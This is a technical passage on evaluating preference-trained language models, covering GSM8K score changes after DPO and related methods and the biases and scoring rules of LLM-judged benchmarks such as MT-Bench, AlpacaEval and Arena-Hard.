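Math results from 2025 are less discouraging. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained four SFT models on UltraFeedback preferences and tested them on the same six benchmarks. The next table gives GSM8K scores before and after plain DPO.

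| Starting model | Source | Before (%) | After DPO (%) | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | Meng and colleagues | 28.13 | 21.76 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | Liu and colleagues | 38.8 | 31.8 | −7.0 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | Gao and colleagues | 40.71 | 30.4 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | Meng and colleagues | 46.32 | 38.67 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | Gao and colleagues | 50.57 | 54.81 | +4.2 |
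| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 68.69 | 54.51 | −14.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 75.7 | 75.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Gao and colleagues | 81.43 | 82.79 | +1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | Gao and colleagues | 41.93 | 44.43 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 87.4 | 88.5 | +1.1 |

(The Llama 3 8B Instruct rows use preference labels from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than the PairRM behind the earlier table.)

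DPO lowered the Mistral SFT model's score in all three papers, so that fall looks reliable. The scores of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did not fall. SimPO did better than DPO on Qwen, raising its score to 85.2%.

Gao and colleagues started from the Llama 3 SFT model that Meng and colleagues had released, but DPO raised the score in one paper and lowered it in the other. The two papers' scores for that model before DPO already differ by four points, so the tests can't have been identical. The DPO settings may also have differed.

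These results, together with the rises after DPO that Saeidi and colleagues found, show that training on chat preferences does not always harm math. The effect depends on the method even for Mistral 7B after SFT, whose math score DPO lowered each time. Meng and colleagues found that KTO raised this model's score from 28.1% to 38.5%, and ORPO raised it to 42.2%. The evaluator therefore has to test each combination of model and method.

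Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, report results that seem even better. Their method resembles SimPO but ignores every pair in which the preferred reply already leads by the required margin. They too trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ArmoRM labels. In their table, the starting model scores 68.69% on GSM8K, compared with 71.34% after SimPO, 73.01% after DPO and 76.42% after KTO. On these figures, all three methods improved the model's math.

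I would be wrong to take that at face value, and so would anyone else.

In Wu and colleagues' table, the starting model's scores match those reported by Meng and colleagues to two decimal places on all six benchmarks, but the scores for SimPO, DPO and KTO do not. Wu and colleagues most likely copied the starting model's scores and measured the others in their own set-up. Running the starting model once in that set-up would show whether DPO raised or lowered the score. If the starting model scored the 75.7% that Liu and colleagues found, DPO's 4.3-point gain would become a 2.7-point loss.

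Their commentary needs the same caution. They describe RePO's 66.49% with the older PairRM labels as lower than the scores of SimPO and R-DPO, another DPO variant, but their table lists those scores as 50.72% and 43.90%.

### Four explanations and their tests

Meng and colleagues suggest that the falls in score they saw may have come from the training data, the training settings, mismatched chat templates during testing, or a loss that improves without making good replies more likely. Each of these causes would have effects that an evaluator can check.

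| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The format changed | Strict scores fall much more than flexible ones | Score the saved replies under both rules |
| Good answers became less likely | Correct solutions lose more probability than wrong ones | Compute the probability of fixed solutions under both models |
| The data taught little correct math | Few pairs favor a correct answer over a wrong one | Check the answers in the training pairs, then retrain on better pairs |
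| The learning rate was too high | The fall shrinks at lower rates | Retrain at two or three lower rates |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. The format check comes first because it needs no new training and no new replies.

### A change of format

A strict score mixes two abilities. Let $A$ be the share of problems that the model answers correctly, and $F$ the share of those correct answers that it writes in the prescribed format. Then

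$$\text{strict score} = A \times F.$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems both before and after training, but uses the required format for 95% of its correct answers before training and only 50% after. Its strict score falls from 57% to 30%, which a reader would mistake for a large loss of math ability.

In a study of 240 training runs, discussed in section 7, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 62.9% on GSM8K with flexible matching and 10.69% with strict matching. Strict matching rejected about five of every six answers that flexible matching accepted.

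Gao and colleagues had the same problem with their own method, Selective DPO, which trains only on the pairs that a model finds easier to learn. The Mistral SFT model's GSM8K score fell from 40.7% to 14.5% after this training. They found that the trained model often had the right answer but gave it in a conversational style, without the hash marks. They don't say how often, so it isn't clear how much of the 26-point fall this explains. Reporting a flexible score beside the strict one would have made this clear.

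If the strict score falls by 20 points and the flexible score by 2, most of the fall is due to formatting. The evaluator should still read about fifty of the replies that only one rule accepted, since the flexible rule can also pick the wrong number. Rerunning the test with an instruction that spells out the required ending shows whether the model can still produce the format when asked.

A format failure can matter even when the answer is correct. A program that reads the number from a fixed place in the model's output can't use an answer given in friendly prose. The fix is a clearer prompt or some formatted examples rather than more math training.

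### Good answers becoming less likely

If the flexible score falls too, the model is getting more problems wrong. One possible cause is the weakness of the DPO loss described in section 1, which is that the loss can improve while both replies become much less likely. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the preferred reply might fall from −20 to −25 while that of the rejected reply falls from −22 to −40.

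The two log-ratios after training are

$$\log R(y_w) = -25 - (-20) = -5, \qquad \log R(y_l) = -40 - (-22) = -18.$$

The loss is therefore

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1 \times (-5 + 18)\big) = -\log\sigma(1.3) \approx 0.241.$$

The loss for this pair has fallen from 0.693, so by that measure the training has gone well. But the preferred reply is now $e^{5}$, or about 148, times less likely than before. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so the lost probability has gone to other replies, and the loss for this pair doesn't constrain which ones.

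Why would training push down a reply that it is meant to favor? The reason is that both replies depend on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected reply. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by a positive multiple of $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the preferred reply then changes in proportion to

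$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l.$$

This is negative whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and $g_l$ is sufficiently longer than $g_w$. For example, if $g_w$ has length 2, $g_l$ has length 3, and the cosine between them is 0.9, the preferred reply changes by $4 - 5.4 = -1.4$ units and the rejected one by $5.4 - 9 = -3.6$. Both fall, but the loss still decreases because the gap between them widens by 2.2.

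Math pairs are especially prone to this because a right and a wrong solution can be nearly the same text. Meng and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", where a single token makes the answer wrong. The text before that token is the same in both replies, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. The wording after it may also be identical and have almost the same context, but training raises its probability in one reply and lowers it in the other.

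Meng and colleagues also found that, after DPO, the preferred reply had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs, which is no better than chance. A low DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model assigns the preferred reply a higher per-token likelihood, though the finding doesn't show that this is what lowered the math scores.

To test the explanation, the evaluator can sample several solutions from the starting model for each of a few hundred GSM8K training problems, sort them into correct and incorrect, and compute the log-probability of every solution under both models.

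Replies written by the starting model must, on average, have a lower log-probability under any other model than under the starting model itself. The average drop is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is never negative, so a fall on its own is not evidence of damage. The relevant comparison is whether the correct solutions lost more log-probability than the incorrect ones. If both lost about the same, the model has probably just changed its style.

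Accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct replies. One correct solution can therefore become 148 times less likely without lowering accuracy, because the model may now reach the correct answer, 72, with different wording. The practical way to estimate the total probability is to sample perhaps twenty replies per problem from each model and count the correct ones.

### Training data without correct math

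As section 2 explained, the choices of a labeller without the correct answers may, on balance, do little to train a model toward correct math. To measure this, the evaluator can take the math pairs whose answers a program can check and compare how often the labeller preferred a correct answer to a wrong one with how often the labeller preferred the wrong one.

When Meng and colleagues switched the labeller from PairRM to ArmoRM for ranking Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies, the GSM8K score after training improved for seven of their nine methods. DPO's score rose from 49.8% to 54.5%, and KTO's from 57.0% to 66.4%. All of these scores were still below the starting model's 68.7%. ArmoRM is a better judge of replies, which reduced the loss, but like PairRM it had no answer key to check them against.

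Gao and colleagues blame Selective DPO's poor result partly on the loss of math questions from its training data. Their method trains extra models on random halves of the data and uses each to compute the DPO loss on the pairs it hasn't seen. It then discards the half of the pairs with the highest loss, which they regard as too difficult for the model. The discarded pairs often include math questions. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, Mistral's GSM8K score recovered from 14.5% to 28.6%.

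The recovery is large for so small a change, and it fits their explanation. It would also fit the format explanation if the added pairs included more solutions in the format required for GSM8K. Missing pairs can't fully explain the drop, because plain DPO on all the data still left the model ten points below its starting score.

They also suggest that larger models escape the problem, citing Gemma 2 9B. But that model is only slightly larger than the 7B models, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which is no larger than Mistral, lost only one point under Selective DPO. The difference seems more likely to come from what the models learned before preference training than from their size.

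The evaluator can test directly whether the preference data caused the fall by removing the pairs that favor a wrong answer, adding pairs that favor a right one, and retraining for the same number of steps. If the flexible score recovers, the data were at least part of the cause.

### Too high a learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each training step. After users complained about the math and knowledge scores of the released SimPO models, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates and measured its GSM8K and MMLU scores with ZeroEval.

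| Learning rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The middle rate gives two-thirds of the gain in win rate and lowers the GSM8K score by 1.5 points. Doubling that rate raises the win rate by another nine points but lowers the GSM8K score by almost twenty more. A developer who chose the rate by win rate alone would pick the model in the last row, which is the one that was released.

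This is the clearest evidence in any of these papers about what causes a fall in score, because only the learning rate changed between the rows. It doesn't show whether a high rate spoils the format, lowers the likelihood of good solutions, or does both.

Gemma 2 9B Instruct reacted differently. Its GSM8K score was 87.4% before SimPO and stayed between 87.4% and 88.3% afterward, at learning rates from 0.0000006 to 0.000001. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to some property of the two models but don't explain it further. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore harm another.

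### Adding an SFT term to the loss

If good replies are losing probability, the obvious remedy is to penalize that directly. Developers do this by adding the SFT loss on the preferred reply to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred reply, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight that the developer chooses. The new term grows when the preferred reply becomes less likely.

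The earlier example shows the effect. Let the preferred reply have ten tokens and let $\lambda = 1$. The last column adds a second way to reach the same DPO loss, in which only the rejected reply loses probability.

| | Start | Both replies fall | Only the rejected reply falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −20 | −25 | −20 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −22 | −40 | −35 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
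| SFT term | 2.000 | 2.500 | 2.000 |
| Total | 2.693 | 2.741 | 2.241 |

DPO alone does not favor either of the last two columns. With the SFT term added, the total is slightly worse than at the start for the first of these and clearly better for the second.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write many solutions to GSM8K's training problems, checked the final answers with a program, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. One round of DPO raised the model's score from 55.6% to 73.1% with the SFT term and to 61.8% without it. The correct solutions became less likely during training without the term, as the explanation predicts, and more likely with it.

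Running SFT first and then plain DPO gave 60.3%, so a separate SFT stage is no substitute for including the imitation term in the loss during DPO.

Their pairs rewarded correct answers, which general chat preferences mostly don't. An experiment by Meng and colleagues provides better evidence for chat preferences. They added an SFT term to SimPO and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ArmoRM labels. The GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering about two-thirds of the points lost with SimPO alone. But the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%, and the ARC-Challenge score fell by almost three points.

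An SFT term in the loss doesn't always preserve math performance either. RRHF, another method that Meng and colleagues tested, has one, but it lowered a Mistral model's GSM8K score from 28.1% to 4.8%, the lowest in their comparison. They write that methods with an SFT component keep their math performance on the ArmoRM data, but RRHF lost ten points there too.

For this Llama model, lowering the learning rate may give a better trade-off between win rate and GSM8K score than adding an SFT term. SimPO at the middle rate reached a win rate of 44.6% and ended 1.5 points below the starting model on GSM8K. With the SFT term, it reached 41.4% and ended 4.6 points below. The comparison is rough because the two GSM8K figures come from different set-ups. Still, it makes sense to try a lower rate first, since that doesn't require changing the loss.

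## Running judged tests with MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

A judge model produced the win rates in the SimPO experiments above, so they depend on which model was the judge, whose replies served as the baseline, and the order in which the judge read the two replies in each comparison. An evaluator has to fix these three choices as well as the settings that an exact-answer test needs.

Papers on preference methods often report results on the same three judged benchmarks, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. For example, *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses all three to test a method that mixes existing preference pairs with newly generated ones. The three benchmarks are scored differently.

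### From prompts to a score

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-turn questions | 805 instructions | 500 prompts |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Baseline | none | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| Judge's output | a rating from 1 to 10 | a probability that the tested model's reply is better | one of five verdicts |
| Final score | average of 160 ratings | average probability | win rate estimated from the verdicts |

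**MT-Bench.** The judge rates each of the two turns separately, which gives 160 ratings. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short explanation before the rating.

The judge's prompt needs to include the whole conversation when it grades the second turn. Zheng and colleagues first tried splitting the turns into separate prompts, and GPT-4 mixed up which model had written what. In one case, two models had each suggested five artworks to turn into activities for children, and the user then asked for a plan for the second suggestion. One model correctly planned an activity around its own second suggestion, a Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down for not using the *Mona Lisa*, the other model's second suggestion.

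**AlpacaEval.** The instructions resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca. The program shows the judge the two replies in random order. The judge gives the probability that the model's reply is better instead of picking a winner, so the win rate is an average of probabilities. If the judge gives a model 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on four prompts, the win rate is 45%, although the model was ahead on two of the four.

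**Arena-Hard** uses difficult prompts that users submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The judge compares the tested model's reply with the baseline's in both orders, on a scale from much better to much worse. A statistical model then converts these verdicts into a win rate against the baseline. The table lists the judge and baseline that Meng and colleagues used. A 2025 revision changed the prompts, the judge and the baseline, so an Arena-Hard score is hard to interpret without a version number.

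### Ratings and comparisons

MT-Bench normally uses single-answer grading, in which the judge sees one model's replies and rates them. The other two benchmarks use pairwise comparison.

Single-answer grading needs only one set of ratings for each new model, whereas comparing twenty models with one another would take 190 pairings. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard reduce this to about twenty by comparing every model with one baseline.

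Ratings are coarse, so two replies of slightly different quality may both get an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected ratings to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. They had GPT-4 judge the same first-turn replies both ways and converted the ratings into verdicts. When both methods picked a winner, they picked the same one 97% of the time. Agreement was only 70% with ties included, because one method often gave a tie where the other picked a winner.

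A team that only wants to know whether preference optimization improved its own model can have the judge compare the trained model's replies directly with the starting model's. This removes the need for a separate baseline, but the resulting score can't be compared with those on published leaderboards.

### Scores from different judges or baselines

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had three judges score the same models against a GPT-4 Turbo baseline. The figures are win rates in percent.

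| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order. But a reader who compared GPT-4's 34.3% in the last row with Mistral Large's 32.7% in the first would wrongly rank GPT-4 higher.

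Changing the baseline has an equally large effect. Under the first judge, the odds of beating GPT-4 Turbo are 0.193/0.807, or 0.239, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.433 for the older GPT-4. If strengths combine as in the simplest rating models, GPT-3.5 Turbo's odds against the older GPT-4 are 0.239/0.433, or 0.553. That is a win rate of about 36%, nearly double its 19% against GPT-4 Turbo.

A judge may also favor its own replies. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and an early Claude model gave itself one 25% higher, though Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish a bias. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same contests between agents using those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons, each preferring its own family's agent in 18% and the other's in 5%. Both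 still favored the GPT-5.5 agent on average.

An evaluator who replaces an old judge with a better one should therefore rerun every model in the table, including the starting model.

### Agreement with people

As noted in section 2, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. The 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compared replies from six models and cast around 3,000 votes.

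These percentages cover only comparisons in which both judges picked a clear winner, which on the first turn was 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert. When Zheng and colleagues included the rest, and counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the replies, first-turn agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts. On the second turn, the figures were 66% and 67%. Random choice would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

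Nor does 85% against 81% mean that GPT-4 judged better than a person. Suppose three experts vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of experts agrees, so agreement among them is 1/3. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two experts out of three. A judge that sides with the majority will look better than the individuals who make up that majority. When Zheng and colleagues compared each with the majority vote instead, individual experts matched it 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%. (The experts may have had some help from their own votes counting toward the majority.)

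Newer judges do not agree with people more often than GPT-4 did. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the MT-Bench votes. When votes that humans had tied were excluded, the judges agreed with people between 79% and 85% of the time. Opus 4.6, released in 2026, scored 85%, the same as GPT-4 in 2023. The most likely reason is that people disagree with one another too often for any judge to score much higher, so this test can no longer show which judge is best.

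Norman and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Opus 4.6 gets only 0.49, and raw agreement reportedly overstates judges' ability by 34 to 41 points.

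Chance agreement alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large. With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.35/0.5, or 0.70. The remaining drop to 0.49 presumably comes from ties, which they exclude from the percentage but apparently include in kappa. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, as long as the percentage and kappa cover the same votes.

### The order of the replies

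To test whether the order of two answers affects a judge's verdict, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions twice. The two answers were therefore about equally good, and each judge compared them in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Favored the first reply shown (%) | Favored the second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
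| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |

(The remaining outputs had the wrong format.)

This test was deliberately hard, and judges reverse themselves less when the models differ more in quality, as section 6 discusses. Consistency also varied by subject, at 86% for math and coding questions but only 42% for writing and 36% for humanities. Order therefore has the most influence on open questions, which are the ones that need a judge.

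The standard prompt already tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, but this is not enough. When Zheng and colleagues removed that instruction, along with the request for an explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%. Adding three sample judgments raised it to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive, and they were not sure whether the samples introduced new biases.

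Running both orders works better. Let $p$ be the probability that a reply would win if order had no effect, and suppose that appearing first adds $b$ to it and appearing second subtracts $b$. The average over both orders is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p+b)+(p-b)\big] = p.$$

Random ordering gives the same result on average, with more noise on any one prompt.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count verdicts that reverse when the answers swap positions. Suppose that, over 500 prompts, a model wins 200 comparisons in both orders, loses 150 in both, and gets reversed verdicts on the other 150. Its win rate is 40% if only consistent wins count, 55% if each reversal counts as half a win, and 57% if the evaluator discards the reversals. All three methods are defensible, so the evaluator has to report which one they used.

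In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that position bias is now negligible. The evidence for this is weak, because he measured the bias by showing each judge two identical replies. The judges of 2023 already passed that test, always returning a tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) shows that the test can miss position bias. The judges in its position control also tied on every identical pair, but their verdicts depended on the order of the replies when only one reply displayed citations.

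Soumik's results on real MT-Bench pairs suggest that the order of the answers still matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 12 of 400 pairs ties when it judged each pair once. When he ran each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the number rose to 54.

Norman and colleagues measured how far the first reply's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Opposite errors cancel in this measure. A judge that picked whichever reply came first on 15 pairs out of 100, and whichever came second on another 15, would score 0 even though its verdict changed with the order on 30 pairs.

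Direct counts of reversals are much less comfortable:

- *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 46.0% of pairs in one collection of long texts and 55.6% in another.
- *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares replies containing advertising, found error rates after a swap that averaged 31% over eight judges, with 24% for the best.
- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

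These tasks differ from MT-Bench, and many of the pairs may be close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six small judges on the readability and quality of texts and found reversals mostly on close pairs. But a model's versions before and after preference optimization often produce close pairs.

The direction of the bias also varies between judges. The 2023 judges mostly favored the first reply. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries where order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever was shown first.

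Asking the judge the same question again does not expose these problems. A judge that always chose the first reply, for example, would give the same verdict every time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their own verdicts but had the two largest position biases.

Soumik advises against swapping the order of the replies on tests where one reply in each pair is clearly better. On LLMBar, a test of this type, swapping lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73.4% to 62.3%. Agreement fell because Soumik counted each reversed verdict as a tie, and no correct label in LLMBar is a tie. The objection doesn't apply to a win rate that counts a reversed verdict as half a win.

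### Wrong answers that pass

Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two models' answers to an arithmetic question. A customer buys five novels at \$20 each, three history books at \$30 each and two philosophy books at \$45 each, for a total of \$280. One model answered \$115 and the other \$295. GPT-4 judged \$295 correct and gave the sum $100 + 90 + 90 = 295$ as justification, although it answered \$280 when given the question alone.

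As a judge, GPT-4 was misled by wrong answers to math problems it could solve itself. On ten math questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading reduced this to 6. Generating its solution in a separate call, then showing it to the judge as a reference answer, reduced it to 3.

The separate call matters because a judge that can see the replies while solving the problem can copy their mistakes. In one example, the problem was to count the integers that satisfy $|x+5|<10$. There are 19, from −14 to 4. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently first, but it reproduced one reply's faulty working almost word for word and got 20.

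The best recent judges have largely overcome this weakness, but many others haven't. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, which has 350 items labeled for objective correctness in areas including math and coding.

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench voters (%) | Agreement with JudgeBench labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
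| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 |

Llama 3.3 70B matches human votes about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro does, but is 30 points worse at recognizing the correct reply. An evaluator who chose a judge by its agreement with people would see no reason to prefer either.

Reference answers are therefore still worth supplying. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. It also warns that a judge with only a reference may reject correct answers that the reference omits. For MT-Bench's math items, a person can check the references once and reuse them.

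### A preference for longer replies

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 replies that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals. One padded reply, about molecular biology, explained transcription and translation twice. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the padded version better in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2.

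Two 2026 studies disagree about whether newer judges still have length bias. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. Soumik used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 50 pairs in which one reply was mostly a padded version of the other, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter reply from the share for the longer one.

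| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the longer reply (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Soumik's design is the better test of length, despite the small number of pairs, because content stays roughly constant within each pair. In ordinary pairs, a longer reply may also be more complete or more rambling, and these effects can offset each other in a correlation. All five of his judges also favored extra length when it was useful, choosing a full answer over a copy cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases.

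More elaborate judging prompts don't necessarily help. When Soumik told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its net preference for the longer reply rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Soumik also found a much stronger bias toward formatted text, which section 5 covers.

### The length-controlled win rate

Developers could raise a model's raw AlpacaEval win rate simply by prompting it for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be as concise as possible or to "Answer with as much detail as possible". GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary replies was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give detail.

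Their remedy is to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both replies had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's reply $z_m$ to the baseline's reply $z_b$:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

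Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from section 1, $\Delta = \text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)$ is the difference in length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The three terms add up to the log-odds of a win.

- **Model.** $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, whatever the instruction and whatever the length. It is negative for a weaker model.
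- **Length.** Dividing $\Delta$ by $s$ puts it on a common scale. The function tanh then squeezes it between −1 and 1, so that extra length has diminishing returns: one standard deviation gives 0.76 and two give 0.96. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length moves the verdict for this model.
- **Instruction.** $\gamma_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ how much that matters for this model. A baseline that is unusually good at code, for instance, is harder to beat on coding prompts.

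To get the controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

For example, take a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8, an instruction term of 0, and a reply one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The log-odds are $-0.4+0.8\times0.76=0.21$, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because its reply was longer.

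The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, because every term is zero. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, so a win rate of 40% becomes 60%.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the published scores of the old ones.

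**Effect on the scores.** Each cell below gives the raw win rate and then the length-controlled one, in percent.

| Model | Concise prompt | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |

The correction shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10, but it is incomplete. Claude 2.1 still gains five points when asked for detail, enough to match GPT-4's score under its ordinary prompt. Some of that gain may be genuine, since asking for detail can improve an answer as well as lengthen it.

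Correcting for length also affects comparisons with preference-trained models. One entry on the leaderboard was a Mistral model trained with DPO, which wrote 16 replies to each prompt and submitted the one that PairRM ranked highest. Its replies averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus. The Mistral system had the higher raw win rate, 34.9% to 29.0%, but Claude 3 Opus led 40.4% to 30.0% once length was controlled.

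**Agreement with Chatbot Arena.** Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking by Chatbot Arena's human voters. Controlling for length raised the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and equals 1 for identical orders, from 0.94 to 0.98. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. For 38 models, 0.94 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 3.8 places and 0.98 to about 2.2.

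This is a worthwhile improvement, but the bootstrap test, which recalculates the correlations on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for it is inconclusive. The models also ranged from weak 7-billion-parameter systems to GPT-4 Turbo. A benchmark can rank such a wide range of models well and still be unable to distinguish two training runs that differ by a point.

**Limits of the correction.** The regression can separate length from quality only if the length difference varies between prompts. If a trained model's replies are longer than the baseline's by about the same amount on every prompt, the length term is nearly constant and the model term can absorb it. The length-controlled win rate would then keep some of the length advantage it should remove.

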